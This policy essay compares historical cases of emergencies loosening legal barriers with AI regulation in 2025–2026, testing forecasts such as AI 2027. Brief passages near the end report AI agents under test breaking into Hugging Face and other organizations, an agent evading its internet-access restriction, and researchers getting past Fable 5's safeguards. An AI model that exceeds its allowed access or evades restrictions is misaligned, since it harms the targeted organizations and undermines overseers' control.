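States meanwhile closed businesses and banned gatherings, so most people faced new restrictions in 2020. Those restrictions have ended, and so have most of the licensing waivers. The Medicare waivers have lasted longer because patients and doctors came to depend on them. Congress has extended them repeatedly, though they lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown of autumn 2025.

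### The Alaska pipeline

Oil companies confirmed a giant field at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's northern coast, in 1968 and wanted to build an 800-mile pipeline from it to the port of Valdez. Environmental groups sued under the new National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. A judge halted the project in 1970. In February 1973 an appeals court blocked it because the builders needed a wider strip of federal land than a 1920 law allowed.

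Congress could have changed the width limit and let the environmental lawsuit continue. On July 13 the Senate voted 61 to 29 against spending eight months comparing the route with one through Canada (League of Conservation Voters, *Alaskan Pipeline Right of Way I*). Four days later it voted 49 to 48 to stop courts from reviewing the pipeline's permits (League of Conservation Voters, *Alaskan Pipeline Right of Way II*, 1973). Vice President Agnew had to break a tie that day, according to Petroleum News' *Alaska gets pipeline, just barely* (2013). Senator Henry Jackson, who had led the environmental law through the Senate, warned that exempting one project "would set a dangerous precedent".

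The vote on court review came three months before the Arab oil embargo began in October, so the embargo did not prompt it. Americans were already worried about fuel that summer, and in the law's preamble Congress cited growing shortages and "insecure foreign sources". The embargo made final passage easy, and the president signed the law on November 16. Without the embargo, the court review clause might have failed in later negotiations, since it had survived by a single vote.

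The *Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act* (1973) is one of the closest precedents for the kind of law a data center builder might want. It ordered federal officials to issue the pipeline's permits. It also let them waive any procedural requirement and skip further environmental study. People had 60 days to sue, and they could claim only that an action violated the Constitution or exceeded the officials' authority under the Act. No judge could suspend a permit before reaching a final judgment.

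The U.S. Congress nevertheless kept much of the substance of the existing law. Permits still had to include the conditions that other laws required, and the companies got no immunity from antitrust law. The Act also made the pipeline's owners pay for damage up to $350 million an incident even if they weren't at fault, with narrow exceptions. Ordinary negligence rules applied above that amount. A fee of five cents a barrel financed a fund for tanker spills.

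The lost lawsuit had also done some good. Congress justified the exemption partly by citing an environmental study the government had finished in March 1972. While the project was stalled, engineers had learned that a hot pipe would thaw the frozen ground beneath it. They redesigned about half the line to stand above the surface, so a waiver in 1970 would have covered a worse pipeline.

Builders laid the first pipe in 1975, and oil flowed in 1977. The exemption was permanent, but it covered only this project, and the general environmental law stayed in force. ProQuest's *93rd Congress* notes that the same Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. But Jackson was right to worry about precedent. In June 2023, Congress ordered approval of the Mountain Valley gas pipeline in Virginia and West Virginia and barred courts from reviewing its permits. It did this as part of a deal on government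 debt, without an embargo or war to prompt it.

### Supersonic flight

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union soon began its own. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the US to building a bigger and faster rival. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* recounts that the opposition began with noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave across the ground, and people in its path hear a boom. One critic estimated that the boom would cover a strip 40 to 60 miles wide.

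In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months to see whether people would get used to them. Over that time, the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, and more than 5,000 people claimed damages, including for broken windows. The FAA still presented the results as encouraging because most people said they could tolerate the noise. But anger over the damage claims turned Oklahoma's Senator Mike Monroney, a strong supporter of aviation, against the program.

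Citizens' groups and environmentalists joined the opposition, as did economists who doubted that the plane would ever make money. Congress ended the funding in 1971, although both foreign rivals had already flown. In 1973 the FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over land because, according to its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of exposure to booms. The agency expected that aircraft might one day avoid sending a boom to the ground, and it allowed for test flights.

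The vote on funding is better evidence about race pressure than the ban is. After 1971 the US had no supersonic airliner of its own to protect, so the ban mostly hurt Concorde. It did little harm to the US in its competition with Europe, which may help explain why it lasted.

In June 2025, President Trump cited foreign rivalry when he ordered the FAA to take the steps needed to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days. His order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Federal Register, 2025), claimed that outdated rules were "ceding leadership to foreign adversaries." The deadline passed on December 3, 2025. The FAA published a proposal on July 2, 2026, and took comments until August 17, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (National Law Review, 2026). The ban was still in force at the end of October 2026, nearly 17 months after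 the order.

The FAA proposal would also replace the 1973 ban with a limit on sonic booms. An aircraft could fly faster than sound if its boom raised air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science puts Concorde's boom at about 0.014 pounds per square inch. That is about 2 pounds per square foot, or 18 times the proposed limit, so Concorde's supersonic flights would still be illegal under the new rule.

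Better technology explains the FAA's proposal to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land at least as well as rivalry does. In February 2025 Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew a test aircraft faster than sound without a boom that could be heard on the ground. It used a technique in which the atmosphere bends the shock wave back upward, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). NASA is also testing a quieter aircraft but, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026), had not yet measured how people in the communities below would react. Popular Science criticizes the FAA for making the proposal before those results are available.

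Congress may speed things up. In March 2026 the House passed a bill that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights that produce no boom on the ground, and the Free Times reported in June that it was waiting in the Senate. Airlines will also need rules on takeoff and landing noise. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) promised a second proposal later in the year. Even with these rules in place, an airline would have to make money from a plane that burns a lot of fuel, which Concorde's owners found difficult.

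### Nuclear power in an energy crisis

Fuel shortages do not always make governments relax their rules. American nuclear power, for example, did not benefit from the shortages of the 1970s. Licensing had become harder in 1971, when an appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to review each plant's environmental effects properly, and the commission issued few licenses for more than a year. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon asked for the time to license and build a plant to be cut from ten years to six.

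In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only to regulate it. Congress gave the nuclear industry nothing like the pipeline act. The new commission tightened fire protection after a worker with a candle started a fire at an Alabama plant in 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, it issued no new operating licenses for about a year. The accident influenced policy more than the second oil shock, which Iran's revolution was causing at the time.

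In 1979 President Carter proposed a broader approach, an Energy Mobilization Board that could fast-track important energy projects and, in some versions, help them avoid existing laws. Environmentalists opposed it, as did conservatives who disliked federal power over the states, and the House killed the bill in June 1980. Congress had exempted one pipeline from the ordinary rules, but it wouldn't create a body to do the same for a whole class of projects.

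The comparison between oil and nuclear power has limits. Oil produced only about a sixth of American electricity in 1973, so new reactors couldn't do much for drivers waiting in line for gasoline. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the embargo, and high interest rates made large plants expensive. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and many utilities would have done so even under looser rules.

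France responded to the same embargo very differently. In March 1974 its government announced a huge nuclear program, and the country later built more than 50 reactors. Parliament never voted on the plan. A state-owned utility built the plants, and opponents had fewer ways to stop them in court. This suggests that a legislature's consent matters mainly in countries where no one else can approve such a plan.

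### Whether emergency controls outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew in the 20th century through a "ratchet". In a war or depression, people demand that the government act, and it takes on new powers. When the crisis ends, it gives up some of them but stays larger than it would have been otherwise. This happens because agencies and their clients want to keep what they have, courts have approved new powers, and the public has got used to them.

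Higgs also explained that governments prefer commands to taxes in an emergency because drafting a soldier, or ordering a factory to sell at a fixed price, hides much of the cost from voters. His examples include powers that lay unused for years. Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a law on trade with enemies that Congress had passed in 1917, during the First World War.

Crises probably do not explain the growth of government as a whole. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest states in Europe, much of it in the peaceful 1960s and 1970s. In *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (2009), Tyler Cowen pointed out that the ratchet was much weaker before the 20th century, so something else must have changed. He credited technologies such as railways and mass communication, which made a large state affordable and easier to run. Higgs's account partly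 answers this objection because he never claimed that a crisis was sufficient. In his account, the federal government stayed small after the depression of the 1890s because officials and many voters still believed it should.

Spending figures also show a weaker ratchet than the title suggests. Federal spending was about 10% of the American economy in 1940, over 40% in 1944 and about 11% in 1948. It rose again later, though partly because of the Korean War and new social programs. Higgs would reply that spending doesn't measure legal powers, and the return of the wartime allocation power in 1950 supports his point.

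The ratchet concerns state power, so it is more relevant to scenarios of government control than to those about hospitals or drug approval. A government that took over AI developers during a race might well keep some control afterward, as happened with atomic energy. The theory applies less clearly to waivers, because waiving a rule can make government smaller. The six cases suggest that a waiver lasts when it creates a group of people who want to keep it, such as Medicare patients treated at home, unlike merchant sailors on uninspected ships.

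### What the falling barriers had in common

| Case | Visible emergency | Scope of the request | What the legislature did | Result for existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War production | World war | Much of the economy | Passed broad acts with time limits | Many waived, most restored by 1947 |
| Atomic bomb | World war | One secret project | Paid, mostly without knowing | Few stood in the way |
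| Covid | Pandemic | Certain medical rules | Authorized waivers within weeks | Rules on remote care fell; vaccine trials stayed |
| Alaska pipeline | Fuel shortage, then an embargo | One pipeline | Ended most court review | Fell for that project only |
| Supersonic flight, 1971–73 | None | One aircraft program | Ended funding | None fell; a ban followed |
| US nuclear power | Two oil shocks | A whole industry | Split up the regulator | Mostly tightened |

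A visible emergency seems to help a great deal in removing legal barriers, but it wasn't enough for nuclear power. People also have to believe that the rule is making the emergency worse. Limits on video appointments plainly kept patients from their doctors during a pandemic, whereas a vaccine trial showed whether the vaccine worked. Reactor licensing was only indirectly connected to the price of gasoline.

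In peacetime, narrow requests to waive legal barriers did better than broad ones. A senator who voted for the pipeline could know its route and read the finished environmental study. A general power to waive rules, like the one Carter wanted, attracts more opponents because it threatens everyone who relies on any of those rules. The special economic zones in AI 2027 fall between the two, since each zone would have a boundary but the request would cover many kinds of law at once. Requests that broad won consent only during the world war.

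Where rules fell quickly, Congress had usually acted. It passed the First War Powers Act in under two weeks and the Medicare waiver early in the pandemic. That speed weakens both AI 2027's assumption that Congress would be too slow to matter and the opposite assumption that a need for legislation would always protect the rules for years. A president who has to go through ordinary rulemaking can be much slower, as the supersonic order shows.

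These cases can't show how often barriers fall. They are famous partly because something dramatic happened, and few histories cover waivers that officials considered and dropped. Even six randomly chosen cases would be too few. If barriers fell in four of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 22% to 96%. The six cases here also all center on the United States, and two come from the same war.

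Peacetime rivalry alone did little in these cases. The strongest evidence for its influence is the atomic law of 1954. Foreign reactor programs helped persuade Congress to end the state monopoly, but American companies also wanted the change, and Congress replaced the monopoly with a licensing system. The supersonic program ended in 1971 despite foreign competition. The claim of foreign competition made in 2025 has so far led to a proposed noise limit.

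None of those rivals threatened to dominate the US, though. Senators who voted against the supersonic airliner risked losing jobs and prestige, and perhaps leaving Americans to cross the ocean in French planes. The president in AI 2027 believes that losing the race would mean military defeat, and a government that believed this might act more as it did in 1942. But the public knew about Pearl Harbor in 1942, while much of the evidence for the president's fear in the scenario is secret. He would have to persuade Congress of an emergency that most voters couldn't see.

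## What governments did to AI rules in 2025 and 2026

From his first week back in office in January 2025, President Trump cited competition with other countries as a reason to loosen AI rules. By early December 2026 he had revoked some federal policies and sped up some reviews, but neither Congress nor a court had overridden a state AI law for him. His administration also imposed the most abrupt new barrier of the period, an order that took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide in June 2026.

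### Federal orders against state laws

Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told agencies to withdraw other policies that stood in the way of American AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says he presented regulation as a sure way to lose a global arms race. Rivalry was thus the stated reason for the change, and developers no longer had to report very large training runs. But this was about the easiest kind of rule to remove, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature.

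The administration's AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", followed in July 2025. It listed more than 90 measures, including test sites where companies could try out AI under lighter supervision, and less federal money for states with burdensome AI laws. The plan assigned tasks to agencies but did not itself repeal any rules.

State laws were harder to remove. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration then tried to limit state laws without new legislation. An executive order of December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal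 Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws.

An executive order doesn't displace a state statute, which normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. EPIC, a privacy group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). As of the end of November, no court had accepted the administration's theory.

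Colorado came closest to losing a law. Its 2024 AI Act covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature had already postponed the act once when Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to give people notice, so the original requirements never took effect. Federal pressure may have contributed, but the lawsuit probably isn't the whole explanation, because local companies had opposed the 2024 law from the start and the governor had doubts when he signed it.

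US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, June 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from adding requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave in place medical licensing and most other state rules for the businesses and people who use AI.

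The technology industry argues for preemption largely on cost. The trade group CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About 94% of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumed. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

The November 2026 elections made broad preemption less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would stand. On November 22, the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states in charge of AI use in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors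 Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. On December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected even to the three-year version, saying in a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Permits, power and economic zones

On the day he released the Action Plan, Trump signed an order on data center permits, which he justified as serving American technological dominance. It told agencies to offer federal land and to look for ways to exempt large data centers from detailed environmental review. These were roughly data centers with at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new demand. But agencies may exempt a class of projects only if it normally has no significant effect on the environment, and the order did not change state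 permits, local zoning or grid connections. Senators were still negotiating a permitting bill in September 2026, which suggests that builders hadn't got what they wanted from the order.

A Supreme Court decision unrelated to AI or China may have helped them more. In May 2025, in a case about an oil railway in Utah, the Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much environmental study is enough. That makes it harder for opponents to stop any large project that needs federal approval, including data centers.

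The largest cut in review time came from the national energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day in office. His administration repeatedly argued that America needed more energy to compete in AI. In April 2025 the Interior Department used the declaration to offer environmental impact statements in about 28 days, instead of what it said was normally up to two years, for oil, gas, coal, uranium and some other energy projects. The statute requiring environmental review stayed in force, but it no longer delayed qualifying projects much. Data centers could benefit only indirectly, through the supply of fuel and power.

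xAI powered its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines that had no air permits, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need them. The county health department approved 15 of the turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived. Neighbors and civil rights groups fought the project throughout. AI 2027 leaves out this kind of dispute, but the outcome fits the scenario because the data center kept running.

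Texas tightened its rules on connecting data centers to the grid. A 2025 law made very large electricity users pay for grid studies and allowed the grid operator to cut off new ones in an emergency. In 2026 the state paused grid approvals for data centers. Texas regulates most businesses lightly, and its government does not object to the aim of beating China, but an overloaded grid threatens the power supply to its voters' homes.

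AI economic zones remain mostly proposals in the US. OpenAI suggested them in November 2024 as a way to speed up data center permits, and some states took up the idea. AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* objects that such zones hand out tax breaks without accountability to residents. Britain went further and named its first AI Growth Zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025, promising faster planning decisions and better access to power. The government's reasons were economic growth and a place among the leading AI nations. Such zones speed up building approvals, which is much less than the zones in *AI 2027* do.

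### Europe delays one set of rules and enforces another

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also delayed the requirements for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028.

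The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, gave simpler rules and competitiveness as its reasons. It also pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Competitiveness is a kind of rivalry, but over investment and growth more than military power. The delay removed no existing protection, because these duties had never applied, but it gave companies 16 more months to sell hiring software without meeting them. In February 2025, the Commission had also dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The AI Now Institute counts that decision as part of a broader European retreat.

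On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained new powers to enforce the EU's rules on developers of general-purpose AI models. The first deadline for the postponed rules on using AI would have fallen that same week. The Commission can now demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw one from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

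### New laws in American states and China

California's governor vetoed a bill on the largest AI models in 2024 under heavy pressure from the industry. A year later he signed a milder one, which has applied since January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models.

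That last duty closes part of the gap in the rules for internal models, a gap AI 2027 relies on. Under California's law, a company in OpenBrain's position would have to report its own view of the danger. It still wouldn't need anyone's permission, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company worth hundreds of billions.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it hasn't been tested yet. Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026, although the trade group CCIA had asked for a veto.

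Since August 2025 Illinois has protected therapists by forbidding companies to offer therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Supporters argued that chatbots could harm vulnerable patients, and therapists' organizations backed the bill. *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI* predicted that professionals would seek protection and justify it on safety grounds, and the Illinois law fits that prediction well.

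China also restricted its own companies. Rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companions, took effect on July 15, 2026. Shortly before that, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom humanlike agents. Companion chatbots contribute little to China's military or scientific position, so race pressure gave the government little reason to leave them unrestricted.

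### Chip exports, where rivalry should have kept the rule

The Trump administration relaxed export controls on chips, even though pressure to win the AI race should favor them. In May 2025 it rescinded a Biden rule capping chip exports country by country, saying the rule stifled innovation. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

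Lau and colleagues report from licensing records that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals removed a legal barrier, but very few of the chips, if any, were shipped.

In November the policy started to tighten again. After press reports that an Nvidia customer in Singapore might have helped China obtain restricted chips, the department put that customer on its trade blacklist. It also addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. House leaders of both parties supported adding stricter chip rules to the annual defense bill.

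At least for a year, a company with good access to the president influenced this rule more than strategic concerns about the AI race did. That is closer to the Centre for Future Generations' scenario, in which companies bargain rules away, than to any in which governments decide based only on who is ahead.

### The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act

The US government has threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company once, in February 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful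 uses. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from military business, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide services without the restrictions.

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the Act would have allowed that depends on what the department ordered. If the department demanded the existing model without the contractual limits, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms. The Act's broad wording on allocating services "upon such conditions" as the president sees fit would support that argument. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service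 and that it sells no one an unrestricted version. An order to retrain the model without its built-in safeguards would be much more like a demand for a new product, and would also raise the question of whether the First Amendment protects training a model as a form of expression.

Rozenshtein thinks a threat like this can work without a ruling if it is credible enough to change a company's behavior. Other AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic refused on February 26, and the government carried out the other threat. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

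On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that these measures were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing its views, without first giving the company a chance to respond, and that Hegseth had gone beyond what the statute on supply chain risks allows. She also noted that the government had contradicted itself by first proposing to treat the company as essential to national security and then calling it a danger. The department remained free to buy AI elsewhere.

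The ruling didn't settle the matter. In a parallel case Anthropic had brought in Washington, D.C., an appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation while reviewing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September, a Pentagon official said the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

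Anthropic turned down the government's contract terms and sued, unlike OpenBrain in AI 2027. The California court had blocked the wider government ban by early April, about six weeks after the ban began, but took six months to reach a final judgment. In AI 2027, AI advances in six months from the first automated coder to a system that speeds up research about fiftyfold.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

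On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defending against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to deny both versions to every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

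The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license to export something. As Lawfare explains, such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that an ordinary regulation needs. As its authority, the department cited a provision of the export control statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports for military intelligence.

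Lawyers disagreed about how solid the letter's legal basis was. The Lawfare essay found the legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The military intelligence regulation concerns users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the letter covered nearly all foreigners and didn't specify the military use at issue. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the foreigner receives the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's weights.

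The department could have replied that rivals extract some of the technology by training their own models on such answers. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though an expert can, with much effort, work backward from the program to its source code. In May 2025, the administration had rescinded the Biden rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the legal tool that came closest to fitting its later purpose.

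The department acted after Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, an interested party, reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30.

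In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). The company also promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Ten days before the suspension, Trump had signed an order asking developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners got them. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, explains that compliance was voluntary. However, the government's ability to take a product off the market overnight makes such a request harder to refuse.

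Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers that same month at the government's request. On June 23, an Anthropic customer sued over the Fable order, but the controls ended a week later, leaving the legal question open for the next model.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". Officials in the scenario become alarmed about a model's hacking ability and tighten security, but they don't recall a model that the public is already using. The Fable episode is a better match for soft nationalization.

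### After the incidents with AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

The companies made the first changes, though no law required them to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and paused more work in September after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. No law would have stopped a competitor from continuing its own work.

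On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The next day the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. According to Axios, the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

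Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December. In November, House members from both parties formed a caucus that will, among other things, assess the causes of AI failures. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Lau and colleagues also mention a business group's proposal to let the government halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Diplomacy* scenario, governments take more than a year to adopt binding limits after a smaller incident, so five months of investigations and drafts is neither fast nor slow by that standard.

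### One gate each from medicine, law and driving

In January 2026 Utah relaxed the rule that only a licensed clinician may renew a prescription. Under a state program that can waive rules for AI experiments, it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's involvement in each case. Doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the experiment excluded painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. The change applied in only one state, and only to patients whom a clinician had already diagnosed. Utah justified the experiment by convenience and access to care, and did not cite China.

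In law, the barrier is the requirement that a regulated firm take responsibility for legal services. In May 2025, England's regulator of solicitors approved Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. The firm qualified under the existing rule. Human solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, clients approve each step, and the system may not suggest case law, an area where language models tend to make things up.

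Federal standards for cars are the legal barrier to driverless vehicles because they assume controls for a human driver. In April 2025 the US transportation secretary cited a race with China when he opened an exemption program to American-built driverless cars. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox received an exemption that August for vehicles without steering wheels or pedals. The exemption covered only demonstrations, so Zoox's rides were free when it opened to the public in Las Vegas in September.

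New York continued to bar commercial driverless taxis. In January 2026 the governor proposed allowing them outside New York City, but withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. The federal exemption made no difference there, because the state decides who or what may drive on its roads.

Of these four decisions, only the federal exemption had rivalry as a stated reason. The Utah and Zoox cases were waivers under existing programs, with limits on the number or type of uses.

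### Two years of rivalry as a test

Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 resembles the conditions under which rules fall in AI 2027. The scenario's special economic zones appear only in 2028, when AI already outperforms experts. A reader who accepted either AI 2027 or "AI as Normal Technology" would have predicted that medical licensing would survive 2026, so its survival does little to show which is right.

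A rule's survival through two ordinary years is only weak evidence that legal barriers hold under race pressure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a particular rule has a 30% chance of falling in those two years if barriers generally yield to race pressure, and a 15% chance if they generally hold. Someone who thinks the two views equally likely and then sees the rule survive should lower their probability that barriers generally yield from 50% to only about 45%. If an emergency raised the 30% to 90% and left the 15% unchanged, the same person should lower it to about 11% after seeing the rule survive.

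The sharpest cut in review time happened under the energy emergency Trump declared, but he declared no emergency over AI itself, and Congress passed nothing like the broad acts of 1941 and 1942. The period is more informative about the early stage of a takeoff, when governments can see powerful models but their economies still depend on human labor. At that stage, companies refused the government, judges ruled against it, and states kept legislating. It is unclear whether they would do the same with a rival two months behind.

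An expectation marked "met" in the table fits events up to early December 2026 but may still fail later. The Government Office for Science's scenarios have no row because they make no forecast. Plan A is a recommendation, so its row shows only whether anyone has adopted it.

| Account | Expectation | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Developers need no approval to use their best models internally | California requires risk summaries but no approval | Met |
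| AI 2027 | The leading company accepts the government's contract terms | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and won in a California court | Not met |
| AI 2027 | Governments waive red tape in special zones in 2028 | American proposals; faster planning in British zones | Too early to tell |
| The Project | The leading companies merge into a government project by 2027 or 2028 | No merger | Too early to tell |
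| Soft nationalization | State control grows in small steps | Export order on Fable 5, early access to models, pressure on releases | Met |
| Plan A | The US and China jointly control AI chips from 2029 | No joint control; American export rules loosened, then began to tighten | Too early to tell |
| Centre for Future Generations | Binding limits follow a serious incident | Company pauses, a voluntary accord and draft bills | Too early to tell |
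| "AI as Normal Technology" | Rules on risky uses continue to limit adoption | Narrow waivers in Utah and for Zoox; accountable solicitors still required in England | Met |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | Race pressure stays focused on building models, not on rules for use | US officials cited China when they widened exemptions for driverless cars | Not met |
| Protectionism essay | Professions gain new legal protection from AI | Illinois banned AI therapy | Met |
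| Competition argument | Governments drop rules once a permissive economy outgrows theirs | No economy has yet grown explosively through automation | Too early to tell |
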